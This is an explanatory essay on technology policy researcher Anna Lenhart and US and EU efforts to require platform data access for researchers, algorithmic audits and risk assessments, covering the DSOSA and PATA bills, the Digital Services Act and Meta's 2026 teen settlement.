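# Anna Lenhart on researcher data access and algorithmic transparency

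## Who Anna Lenhart is, and what access, audits and risk assessments are

Anna Lenhart is an American technology policy researcher who worked as an aide in the US House of Representatives from 2020 to 2023. She studies how people outside a technology company can find out what its products do to the public. She argues that Congress should require companies by law to open some of their data to independent researchers, document the harms their systems could cause, act to reduce those harms and submit to audits. Congress has not passed such a law. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, published days after the November 2026 midterm elections, the media scholar Alice Marwick (2026) was still urging legislators to make data access for researchers mandatory.

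Suppose parents suspect that a video app is showing their teenagers posts that encourage self-harm. The company has records of what its recommendation system, the software that picks what each user sees next, showed to which accounts and how long each person watched. Those records would help a lot in finding out whether the parents are right, but parents, doctors and legislators don't have them.

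### From IBM to Congress and the White House

Lenhart came to the subject as an engineer. She started out in alternative energy and spent most of her twenties as a software developer for nonprofits. By 2018 or 2019 she was a data scientist in IBM's federal government business, working on automated decision systems (software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them) at the housing department, the Social Security Administration and the foreign aid agency USAID. She also led the AI ethics initiative in IBM's federal consulting division. She trained data scientists there in transparency, bias and privacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Anna Lenhart*.

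In February 2023, just after leaving Congress, she told Justin Hendrix (2023), editor of the policy site Tech Policy Press, how that earlier job had changed her mind. In *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer*, she said that researchers, some of them at IBM, were publishing work on algorithmic discrimination and on ways to assess a system's impact. She asked her managers how to apply it, and they agreed to try. Through that work, she said, "it became very clear that we need some laws", along with frameworks and leadership from the government. She didn't describe a scandal or a particular system that went wrong. As she tells it, her managers were willing, which helps her case more than obstruction would have, because even a company that wanted to check its systems had no agreed way to do it.

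Lenhart went to Washington as a 2020 fellow of TechCongress, a program that places technologists in congressional offices. She expected to work on impact assessments but instead joined the House antitrust subcommittee under Representative David Cicilline, which was investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. The two subjects overlapped more than she had thought, because much of the conduct under investigation relied on automated systems. Amazon's software put the company's own products in the "buy box", the default purchase button on a product page, and Apple's put its own apps first in the App Store. Lenhart came to see this as also being algorithmic discrimination, against startups.

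The investigation also gave her a view that outside researchers almost never get. Lenhart (2026) reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that the subcommittee received 1,287,997 documents and interviewed more than 240 people over 16 months. Congressional committees, unlike universities, can subpoena a company's records, but Congress seldom investigates on that scale. House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023, and Lenhart blames the shortage for "investigations" that amount to a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media. She proposes hiring more staff. The staffing figures also support her older argument for standing disclosure rules, because committees with so few staff cannot spend 16 months on every product that raises concerns.

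Her fellowship was ending when rioters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. She had spent the past year reading company documents about online advertising and the spread of information, and she told Hendrix that the attack made her certain she had to stay. About a month later she joined Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had worked in advertising technology and had just joined the House committee responsible for consumer protection online. Lenhart built Trahan's technology portfolio from scratch and helped write the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act (DSOSA), a 2022 bill on platform transparency and risk. She is therefore advocating for her own work when she speaks about such bills, and she worked on the Democratic side throughout her years in the House.

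On March 1, 2023, she became a policy fellow at George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics (IDDP), under its director, Rebekah Tromble. Her job was to bring research on online safety to people writing policy. She was also working on a doctorate at the University of Maryland about how the public takes part in technology policy. She then served as a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. IDDP's staff profile, *Anna Lenhart*, listed this as an assignment, so she kept her place at George Washington. The Org's business directory profile, *Anna Lenhart*, gives 2024 as the start date. The speaker profile for the 2025 re:publica conference, *Anna Lenhart*, described the White House post as recent.

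Her current position is uncertain. *Balancing the Needs of Social Media Research with the Perspectives of High-Profile Figures* (Lenhart, 2025), published in November 2025, lists her as a policy fellow at George Washington University, as does Tech Policy Press' contributor profile, *Anna Lenhart*. The Federation of American Scientists and the Knight First Amendment Institute, in a profile also called *Anna Lenhart*, both call her an independent scholar. None of the three profiles is dated, so November 2025 is the last date for which her affiliation is clear.

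### What outsiders can see, and how they lose it

Researchers without a legal right to a company's data can get it in a few ways. The company may offer them a tool, often an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's software request data in bulk. Researchers can also scrape, which means running a program that copies public web pages. They can ask users to donate data, for instance by installing a browser extension that records what appears in their feeds. Occasionally, an employee leaks documents.

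None of these would settle the case of the video app. APIs and scraping mostly yield public posts, so researchers can find the self-harm videos but not the teenagers who watched them. Donated data records real feeds, but families who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and a browser extension misses whatever a teenager watches in a phone app. Leaks can reveal much more. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released internal documents that included the company's own research on Instagram and teenage girls. But a leak happens once, and outsiders can't go back to request the data they need for their next question.

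Another weakness of tools that companies offer voluntarily is that the company can withdraw them. For years Twitter gave researchers free access to its API. On February 2, 2023, three months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that free access would end, and in late March it introduced paid tiers. The cheaper one cost $100 a month and let a researcher read 10,000 posts, a tiny sample for studying how a rumor spreads. Academics who could not afford more had to shrink their projects or drop them.

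Researchers who scrape a platform face a different risk, a lawsuit. On July 31, 2023, Twitter, by then renamed X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had scraped the site in breach of its terms of service and had improperly obtained data through someone else's login to a commercial monitoring tool, and it sought damages for lost advertising. A federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed the suit on March 25, 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The dismissal didn't give anyone a right to X's data, and a small research group could reasonably conclude that publishing a critical report might lead to months in court.

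CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2016, lasted longer. Journalists and researchers used it to track which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, and directed users to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. The library is open to academics and nonprofit researchers who apply, but not to most commercial newsrooms.

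In *Platform Researcher Access Tools & The Brussels Effect*, Lenhart (2023) listed the X lawsuit, Meta's plan to close CrowdTangle and a TikTok research API that she called "lackluster", and wrote that such headlines had led to "a sense of desperation" among American researchers. Two years later, IDDP's *Performing in Autonomy Theater* (2025), the study behind her November 2025 article, described voluntary access as becoming more restricted. The core of her argument for a legal mandate is that no US statute obliged Twitter or Meta to keep their tools open.

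### Section 230 and the Digital Services Act

Parents who believe an app harmed their child might consider suing, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects any "interactive computer service" from most lawsuits over what its users write. The term includes social networks and most other sites that carry users' posts. Without that protection, according to *Toward Textual Internet Immunity* (2023), platforms would face a crippling duty to check an enormous number of posts for defamation and other unlawful content.

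When Lenhart arrived in Congress, most proposals for regulating platforms would have amended Section 230. There were dozens of them, and by 2023 she thought the number might have passed a hundred. Because liability for content is "tricky", as she told Hendrix, she and a colleague instead treated content moderation as a set of processes, made up of algorithms, people and design choices, and looked for ways to make companies run those processes better. By "better" she meant that a company should write policies that reflect its values, carry them out well, and think about the risks to society and how to reduce them, not that it should remove more or fewer posts.

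For the video app, this shifts attention from the single self-harm post to the system that recommended it. A regulator would not have to decide whether a given video is lawful speech, which is a hard constitutional question in the United States. But a better process does not compensate a family whose child has already been harmed, so people who want redress have reason to keep pressing for changes to Section 230 as well.

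The European Union put this approach into law in 2022 with the Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose, undergo yearly independent audits at their own expense, and give vetted researchers access to data.

### Researcher access, audits and risk assessments

The DSA and the American bills Lenhart worked on contain a few kinds of duties that people often confuse. These duties differ in who conducts the examination, what it covers, and who learns the result.

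| Instrument | Who looks | At what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access | People outside the company, usually academics or nonprofits | Data the company holds | Anyone, once the researchers publish |
| Internal audit | The company's staff, or a firm it pays | How the system behaves, measured against a stated standard | The company, and others if a law requires it |
| External audit | Someone with no contract with the company | The same, but usually from outside the system | Whoever the auditor chooses, often the public |
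| Risk assessment | The company itself | Harms the product could cause and steps to reduce them | The company, and a regulator or the public if a law requires it |

Researcher access is the most open-ended of these because the researcher chooses the question. A psychologist studying the video app might ask for records, with names removed, of every post the system recommended to users aged 13 to 17. How much the psychologist can learn depends heavily on which data the arrangement covers. In *Seeing the Digital Sphere* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that the public can understand the risks children face online only when public platform data is accessible. That seems right, but public data alone wouldn't be enough for this study. It would show that a self-harm video exists and how many people liked it, but not whether the system recommended it to teenagers. Answering that requires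 exposure records, which are private and far more sensitive.

Lenhart's own research found that even public posts raise privacy questions. In February 2024 she and Brandon Silverman, a co-founder of CrowdTangle, interviewed 18 Americans with more than 25,000 followers each. The interviewees knew that strangers and marketing firms were watching their accounts, and they expected little privacy, but they still wanted researchers to respect a decision to delete a post. They also worried about the children and passers-by who appear in their videos. Lenhart concluded that researchers should check whether a post is still up before quoting it, and that legislators should leave the details to flexible ethics guidelines. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and people with large followings are not typical users. A teenager whose viewing history ended up in a dataset would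 have a much stronger claim to protection than the people interviewed.

An algorithmic audit tests a system against a standard. For the video app, the standard might be that an account with a stated age of 13 should receive no self-harm videos in its first thousand recommendations. An internal auditor can test this using the company's real logs and code. An external auditor without that access might open a batch of accounts with that age, scroll through their feeds and record what comes up. This requires no advance permission, but the test accounts only imitate teenagers, and opening them may break the platform's terms of service, the kind of breach that X alleged in its lawsuit. The DSA calls its audits "independent", but the platform hires and pays the auditor, so they count as internal in the sense used in the table, even though the law sets conditions to keep the auditor free of the company's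 influence.

A company writes its own risk assessment. The video app's maker would write that its recommendation system could lead teenagers to self-harm content, estimate how often this happens, and list its safeguards, such as a filter or a limit on repeated videos about the same subject. The company knows its system best and can assess the risks before a product launches, when outsiders have nothing to study. But it also has an incentive to find the risk small and the filter effective. Lenhart would therefore pair the assessment with researcher access, which she described to Hendrix as an "independent check" on how platforms work and what harm they may cause. If the company reports that its filter catches nearly all self-harm videos, a researcher with the exposure records can count the ones that got through.

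All of this needs someone in government to write the rules, read what the companies file and decide who counts as a qualified researcher. Lenhart thought this was unavoidable. In early 2023 she named it as one of the main obstacles in Congress, where Republicans had little interest in funding a new agency or a new bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

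## 2021 to 2022: audit and risk assessment rules drafted in Congress

Lenhart told Hendrix that liability for content was tricky "for a wide range of reasons" but didn't list them. At least two apply to the video app. Most self-harm videos are lawful speech, so parents who got past Section 230 would often have no legal claim. And a company that feared a lawsuit over every post would delete whatever looked risky, including a teenager's post about how she stopped hurting herself. Rules about processes avoid both problems, because Congress could require the company to study how its recommendation system affects teenagers and punish it for lying about the results.

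Such rules require companies to follow a procedure but don't guarantee a good outcome. A company could honestly report that its system steers some teenagers toward self-harm videos, adopt a weak filter, and still comply. Lenhart wanted the law to give companies an incentive to run these processes better.

### The Social Media DATA Act

Trahan's first attempt, the *Social Media DATA Act*, would have made platforms open up only their advertising data and left access to other data for further study. She and Representative Kathy Castor introduced the bill on May 20, 2021. It covered consumer platforms with more than 100 million monthly users. Each would have had to keep a searchable library, open to academic researchers and the FTC, of ads from anyone who spent $500 or more on ads in a year. For every ad, the library would have described the audience the advertiser asked for and the audience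 that saw it, and the platform would have had to calculate both in the same way.

Suppose a landlord asks a platform to show an apartment ad to all adults in Boston, and the platform's software shows it mostly to white users. The ad is lawful and the landlord did nothing wrong. A researcher who compared the audience the landlord requested with the audience that saw the ad would see that the problem lay in the delivery system. Reviewing individual ads would not reveal this.

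The bill also told the FTC to set up a working group of researchers, privacy advocates and companies. Within a year, the group would help the FTC write a code of conduct for researchers and advise Congress on what other data the platforms should share. Hendrix reports in *Social Media DATA Act Proposed* that Tromble, later Lenhart's director at George Washington, thought this group was "in many ways even more important than the ad data". Lenhart recalled that when she asked public interest groups for help with the bill, many had never considered whether researchers should have access to platform data. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Social Media DATA Act* (2021).

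### DSOSA, step by step

On February 18, 2022, Trahan introduced a far larger bill, the *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022*. It covers "hosting services", defined as interactive computer services under Section 230 that store what users post and whose owners have sales or a market value above $2.5 million. Its duties increase with the size of a service's US audience.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
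|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Any service above the $2.5 million floor | Publish its content rules and, at least yearly, a report on how it enforces them |
| Covered platform | Public-facing services with at least 10 million US users a month | Let users appeal removals; give certified researchers data |
| Large covered platform | Public-facing services with at least 66 million US users a month | Assess risks and report on mitigation; obtain a yearly audit; offer a feed that ignores personal data; keep an ad library and a stream of widely seen public posts |

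A video app with 30 million American users, most of them teenagers, would have to share data with researchers but would be exempt from the risk assessment and the audit.

Large platforms would have to look for three classes of "systemic risk". The first is the spread of illegal content, goods or activity through the service. The second is discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, whether by the company or as a result of what it does. The third covers malfunctions, manipulation and dangers that come with the normal operation of the service. It includes the amplification of posts that break the company's own rules and could foreseeably harm minors, public health, elections, civic discourse, public security or vulnerable groups.

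Self-harm videos would usually belong in that last class. By relying on the company's own rules, the drafters kept the government from deciding which lawful posts are bad. But a company could shorten its list of risks by loosening its rules. If the app permitted videos describing self-harm, the company's lawyers could argue that recommending them was not among the listed risks, though the bill's wording allows for risks it doesn't list.

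The drafters also considered the First Amendment. CAAD's *Climate Disinformation and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act* (2023), a brief from a coalition against climate disinformation, argued that the bill was more likely to survive in court because it named no specific topic such as climate and gave no orders about moderation. The brief is only partly right, because the bill names elections, public health and minors. In August 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content and plan how to reduce it. The judges held that the state was probably compelling companies to give opinions about speech. DSOSA would have required similar risk reports, so writing rules about processes does not remove the constitutional problem.

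Once a company had identified a risk, it would have to document in detail what it was doing about it. At a German Marshall Fund panel on June 15, 2022, Lenhart emphasized "scenario planning", in which a company imagines how people could misuse its product or how it could go wrong, and records how it is preparing. She gave influence operations and elections as examples, and said this was something companies would "need to do" (transcript in Hendrix (2022), *Peering Inside the Platforms*). The bill, however, only lists threat modeling, red-teaming (having testers attack a product before release) and crisis protocols among the measures a company "may" use, along with bias tests, better-trained moderators and designs suited to children's ages. A company that used none of these would still comply if it accurately described what it did instead.

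An independent organization would then audit the company every year and give an opinion on whether it had described every systemic risk it knew about, used adequate methods for finding risks, and carried out the measures it reported. The audit would also cover the company's transparency report and its treatment of researchers. Because the company would hire the auditor, this would be an internal audit, like those under the DSA.

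Certified researchers would provide a check that the company did not pay for. They would need to belong to an FTC-approved university or nonprofit and renew their certification each year. The FTC would consider giving them access to records of who saw what and whether a recommendation led them to it, which the psychologist studying the video app needs. It would also consider access to archives of removed posts and details of what an algorithm is built to maximize. Companies would have to strip identities from private data and from anything about children under 13. The bill would also protect certified researchers from lawsuits for opening test accounts or collecting data that users donate. The FTC would decide which data companies must share and which they may share voluntarily, so the bill doesn't guarantee that the psychologist would get the records she needs.

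The bill relied so heavily on the FTC that it would have given the agency a new bureau with at least 500 staff, including 80 technologists and 15 constitutional lawyers, and $500 million a year, more than the agency's whole budget at the time. The bureau would write the detailed rules, certify researchers, receive the risk reports and audits, and publish an annual summary of the risks across large platforms. The risk reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public would see only the agency's summary. The *Fact Sheet* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office incorrectly describes the reports themselves as published.

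DSOSA left Section 230's protection for users' posts in place but barred companies from using it as a defense against the bill's duties. A company could be punished for missing a required report, or for filing one with a false statement or a misleading omission, but it would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill had five sponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan's *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* (2022) shows that the bill was referred to a subcommittee four days after it was introduced, and lists no later action.

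### The hub and the spokes

At the German Marshall Fund panel, Lenhart explained how DSOSA fit with other bills. She described a hub of common rules for assessing and reducing the risks of algorithms, with spokes that add duties for particular fields.

One part of the hub was the voluntary guidance on managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then drafting. The other was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, from Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, which would direct the FTC to require impact assessments of automated systems used in important decisions about people. Lenhart agreed that these would be internal audits. She said the FTC could check that companies were doing them, but "that's really where it stops". Wyden and other senators reintroduced the bill in June 2025, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act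 of 2025* (2025) lists it as pending in committee.

For a spoke, she turned to classrooms. Say a company sells a math program that predicts which students will succeed in Advanced Placement (college-level) classes, and advertises that it raises test scores. At the hub, the company would assess whether the predictions were wrong more often for some groups of students than for others, and would work to reduce the gap. Lenhart would then add duties specific to schools:

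- The company would have to monitor whether the program improves learning, since it claims that it does. Officials have long reviewed curricula, she pointed out, and she saw no reason to exempt software.
- A task force from the FTC and the Department of Education could audit products at random, or audit the largest ones.
- Educators would get a summary of the findings, because local officials choose most of what schools buy.
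- Lawmakers would ban some uses outright. Her example was apparently facial recognition in classrooms, though the transcript is garbled at that point.

Trahan's office had proposed parts of this a year earlier, in a July 2021 discussion draft on education technology (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2021). The draft would have required companies to explain the research behind any feature meant to help students learn. Each January, they would file an assessment with the FTC, state and local law enforcement officials and school districts, and post a public version. But the line on independent auditors was only a "placeholder for discussion", and the outright bans covered the sale of student data and its use in advertising. The draft also let people harmed by a violation sue for damages. Trahan's office evidently had no general objection to liability, so Lenhart's argument is best read as one about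 speech.

Speech was also why she treated social media audits differently. She was happy for officials to audit a math program, but she thought the government "shouldn't be the only auditor" of a social network, where an audit examines how a company handles what people say. An official who can fail a platform's safety systems can also pressure it to remove critics of the administration, and an outside firm has less reason to do so. But DSOSA would only partly separate auditors from the government, because the FTC would define what makes an auditor independent, decide what the auditor sees and receive the report.

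### Objections to audits

Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow and computer scientist who studies how audits work in other industries, supported audits but doubted that laws like these would make them effective. She was wary of relying on companies' self-reporting. She said Facebook had a record of obscuring details of its systems, and that exceptions for trade secrets encourage more of this. Lenhart replied that DSOSA would give auditors access to raw data, let the FTC decide what counts as a trade secret, and add certified researchers as another check. This is a good answer if the FTC writes strong rules, since the bill leaves it to the agency to specify what auditors may see.

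Raji also objected that anyone can call themselves an algorithmic auditor. A platform could meet the DSA's requirement by hiring a friendly firm with no relevant skill, whereas financial auditors must pass exams and answer to a professional body. DSOSA requires "proven expertise" in risk management and proven objectivity but sets up no license or exam. Raji acknowledged that people from the communities a system harms may find it hardest to qualify for a license.

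Her most important objection was that lawmakers specify what goes into an audit but neglect what happens afterward. Audit systems in other industries include deadlines for companies to respond, registries of audit reports and fines for ignoring the findings. She said New York City's law on hiring software concentrated on the contents of the audit. Later evidence supports her objection. The law requires employers that use such software to publish a bias audit, but lets them decide whether their software is covered. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. DSOSA has the same weakness, because it would punish a company for misdescribing a danger but not for leaving it in place.

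Lenhart had partly answered this earlier in the discussion, when the moderator, Ellen Goodman, asked about financial audits. Lenhart said that accountants outside government check companies against laws that Congress sets, and that Congress tightened the rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. She expected the same back and forth with audits of algorithms, and said to "just start doing them" and "course correct as needed".

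Starting with imperfect audits is reasonable, since nobody can design a perfect one in advance. But the Enron example is less reassuring than she made it sound. Federal law had required audits of public companies since the 1930s, and Enron's auditor, which Enron paid, approved its accounts until shortly before the collapse. Congress acted because the bankruptcy made the failure public. If an auditor wrongly approves the video app's filter, teenagers will keep seeing self-harm videos, and no comparable event will expose the mistake. Lenhart's plan may therefore depend on researcher access to prompt a correction.

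### What mandated audits have shown since

Platforms published the first DSA audit reports in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting firms. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. These rules partly provide the consequences Raji wanted.

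Despite fears that paid auditors would approve everything, they gave several platforms negative conclusions on particular duties. But where the law is vague, auditors often measured a company against benchmarks the company had chosen. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on matters the European Commission was already investigating, which were among the most serious. The law's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation the Commission had opened almost a year before the first audit reports appeared.

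Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in an October 2024 essay for Lawfare that audits push platforms to treat decisions about speech as banks treat compliance, favoring whatever they can standardize and count. A platform can show an auditor that it answered 95% of complaints within a day much more easily than it can show that it answered them wisely. This is a particular problem for Lenhart's approach, because auditors who assess processes may reward tidy ones over good ones.

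The most powerful platform audit in the United States so far came out of a lawsuit. On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check compliance, with access to Meta's relevant data, systems, records and staff, except for legally privileged material. The auditor will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publish summaries, and courts can enforce the terms (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

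Meta must hire the auditor itself, so the audit is again internal. But it meets two of Raji's objections better than DSOSA would have. The auditor tests against definite limits, for example by checking whether a 15-year-old can open Instagram at 2 a.m. Meta also faces a court if it fails, whereas DSOSA's auditor could only have recommended changes. The settlement forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). DSOSA would similarly have punished false reports.

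The case complicates the choice between processes and liability. According to the California Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states sued over features that they said drove compulsive use. They targeted design choices, as Lenhart had urged legislators to do, but used the threat of liability to get an audit that Congress had not required. The result binds only Meta, whereas a statute would also bind its competitors. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge signed the judgment the same day, giving Meta six months, until late February 2027, to make the product changes.

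## 2022 to 2026: the stalled US access bill and the use of European law

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) concentrates on getting data to researchers and the public, and leaves out DSOSA's risk assessments and audits. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, has led it since 2021. It isn't Lenhart's bill, but she has grouped it with DSOSA as a comprehensive transparency bill. PATA has had more time and more Republican support than her bill did.

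### How PATA would work

Under the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), the psychologist studying the video app would need a post at an American university or nonprofit, and either approval from an ethics board or an exemption. She would then apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research.

The NSF would judge the project's scientific merit and, after consulting the FTC, decide which of the company's data the researcher needs. The company must be able to provide the data without undue burden, and the researcher must have no other way to get it. Private messages, biometric data and precise locations would be excluded. The FTC would set privacy and security terms, such as encryption, a log of the researcher's keystrokes, or a requirement to work in a secure physical or virtual room.

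The company could appeal to the two agencies on the grounds that it can't provide the data, that sharing it would endanger security or privacy, or that the safeguards are too weak. If it lost, it would have to comply, and if it refused, the psychologist or her university could ask a federal court to compel it. Before she published, the FTC would check her paper for personal information and trade secrets.

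She would have a stronger claim to the exposure records than under DSOSA, which left the FTC to decide what companies must share. But PATA applies only to platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. An app with 30 million users would be exempt, although DSOSA would have given researchers access to its data.

PATA would also make platforms publish some information for everyone, under rules written by the FTC:

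- a searchable collection of widely seen posts, and of posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers
- a sample of public posts weighted by views, which would show what people saw and not merely what people posted
- a library of ads
- a report, at least twice a year, on what the recommendation algorithms are built to maximize and which signals matter most to them
- statistics on posts that broke the platform's rules, including how many people saw them
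- "data dictionaries" describing the company's main datasets, so that researchers know what to request

The bill would give researchers and journalists who collect data themselves a safe harbor from lawsuits and prosecution. It would cover scraping, data that users donate and test accounts, provided that the project informs the public, protects users' privacy and doesn't strain the platform. It would probably have protected the scraping that X sued over. Companies could still block scrapers by technical means, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. A platform could therefore delete the psychologist's test accounts, but it couldn't sue her for opening them.

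### From the 2021 draft to the current bill

| Version | Monthly users needed | Who could apply | If a platform withheld data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, December 2021 | 25 million | University researchers | Fines up to $10,000 per violation; loss of Section 230 protection in some lawsuits |
| S.5339, December 2022 | 50 million | University and nonprofit researchers | The same |
| S.1876, June 2023 | 50 million | University and nonprofit researchers | FTC enforcement, with no Section 230 penalty |
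| S.3292, December 2025 | 50 million | University and nonprofit researchers | FTC enforcement |

The early draft gave companies more control over research. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, the psychologist would have had to send her paper to the platform before publishing it, and the platform could have objected. The draft also created an office inside the FTC to run the program. The later versions drop that office and have only the FTC review papers before publication.

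Coons formally introduced the bill on December 21, 2022, with one other Democrat and two Republicans, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce legislation to provide public with transparency* (2022). That version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, included a narrow Section 230 penalty. Parents suing a platform over harm to their child could have overcome its immunity only if the FTC or a court had found that it illegally withheld data and the withholding had contributed directly and substantially to the harm. Few families could have met both conditions. In 2023, Coons offered PATA as an amendment to a bill on child sexual abuse material and then withdrew it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. A month later, he reintroduced the bill without the penalty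 and with six sponsors, three from each party.

The 2023 bill expired with that Congress. Coons and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) on December 1, 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, joined them in January 2026. In August 2026, PRIA's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, still listed the bill as introduced. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

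### Why Congress did not pass it

In February 2023, two months after PATA was first formally introduced, Lenhart told Hendrix she thought a technology law needed several things at once, including a finished text, agreement among congressional leaders, a White House asking for that particular bill, and a scandal to force action. When the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data broke in 2018, nobody had a well-discussed privacy text ready. When Haugen's documents came out in the fall of 2021, neither PATA nor DSOSA existed. Coons released his draft that December, a couple of months too late.

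The Senate's rules were another obstacle. A transparency law creates new regulations and so needs 60 senators, whereas the 2022 climate law needed only 50 because it worked through tax incentives, which can pass under special budget rules. President Biden talked about protecting children online, but Lenhart saw no push from the White House for a specific bill. The parties also hadn't settled who in government should vet researchers and protect users' privacy.

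Her account fits 2021 well but explains less of what came later. By mid-2023 PATA had a detailed text and Republican sponsors, and it relied on the existing NSF instead of a new office, but it still didn't reach a vote in the full Senate. The 60-vote rule can't be the whole explanation either, because the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 and then died in the House.

The lack of a White House push looks more important. The Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, became law in May 2025 after Melania Trump campaigned for it. But that law also requires much less of companies than PATA would, so its passage only modestly supports Lenhart's view.

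### Compelled speech, privacy and trade secrets

Platforms can argue that forcing them to report how they handle posts violates the First Amendment. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services, if the burden isn't excessive. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made platforms report whether and how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought it would force companies to take positions on contested subjects.

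PATA is easier to defend because its moderation statistics follow each platform's own rules and the number of people who watched a video is a plain fact. A ranking of the signals that drive recommendations is riskier, because the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging users' posts can be protected expression. The ad library could also be open to challenge, because in 2019 another appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish details about political ads on their websites, though a court might treat a social network differently.

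The safe harbor avoids this objection because it doesn't require a platform to publish anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* praises the bill for shielding researchers. Coons has drafted a Senate amendment that would enact the safe harbor by itself. The safe harbor may be the easiest part of PATA to pass, but it would not give the psychologist any exposure records.

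Cambridge Analytica is also the best argument for worrying about privacy, because the consultancy got its data from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan of Cambridge University, who had collected it through a personality quiz. PATA would forbid researchers to identify users, share the data or use it commercially, and would expose them to prosecution if they broke the security terms. It would also exclude anyone who works with law enforcement or intelligence agencies, and bar the government from seeking the data from researchers. These rules would have outlawed what Kogan did. Even so, a long list of the videos a teenager watched could reveal who she is without her name, so the FTC should insist on the secure room for records like those.

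Companies also have a constitutional argument about trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation for revealing them. To address this, PATA would keep trade secrets out of the public disclosures and have the FTC check papers for them before publication. The drawback is that a federal agency would read research on powerful companies before the public does, with no deadline for finishing its review.

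These safeguards all depend on agencies treating researchers fairly, which became harder to assume in 2025. In April the NSF announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe on protected speech, and it canceled grants. The FTC investigated Media Matters, a nonprofit that had reported on ads appearing beside Nazi posts on X. In August a federal judge blocked the agency's demand for documents, finding that it was probably retaliation. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the cuts in research funding as part of a wider trend toward limiting independent scrutiny.

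PATA forbids rejecting an application because of the applicant's politics, but not because of the application's subject, and no court could review the decision. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) warns that countries copying Europe's access rules without adequate safeguards risk political capture. PATA carries the same risk, which a right to appeal rejections in court would reduce.

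### Lenhart's argument from Europe

With Congress stalled, Lenhart looked to the DSA. She told Hendrix that companies had made the same excuses throughout her time in Congress: the proposal was too complicated, they didn't have the data, and smaller firms couldn't afford it. Aides who cover many subjects often have no time to check such claims. She argued that once a company had built a research tool for Europe, it could no longer call the tool impossible, and extending it to the United States would cost little more. The DSA also puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, which addresses the concern about smaller firms.

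She hoped the law would divide the industry too. Some companies might make similar disclosures in the United States early, to encourage American rules that matched the European ones. They would then resent competitors who disclosed nothing and ask Congress to require disclosure from everyone. Lenhart said this had happened with voluntary safety standards for other products. She thought advocates had one or two years to use the opportunity.

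In October 2023 Lenhart added the caveat that disclosure rules may not produce the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide, often because making one product is simpler than making two. Apple, for example, put the charging port that Europe required on iPhones everywhere. But a disclosure rule doesn't require any change to the product, so a platform can run the same app in the US and Europe and give data only to researchers in Europe.

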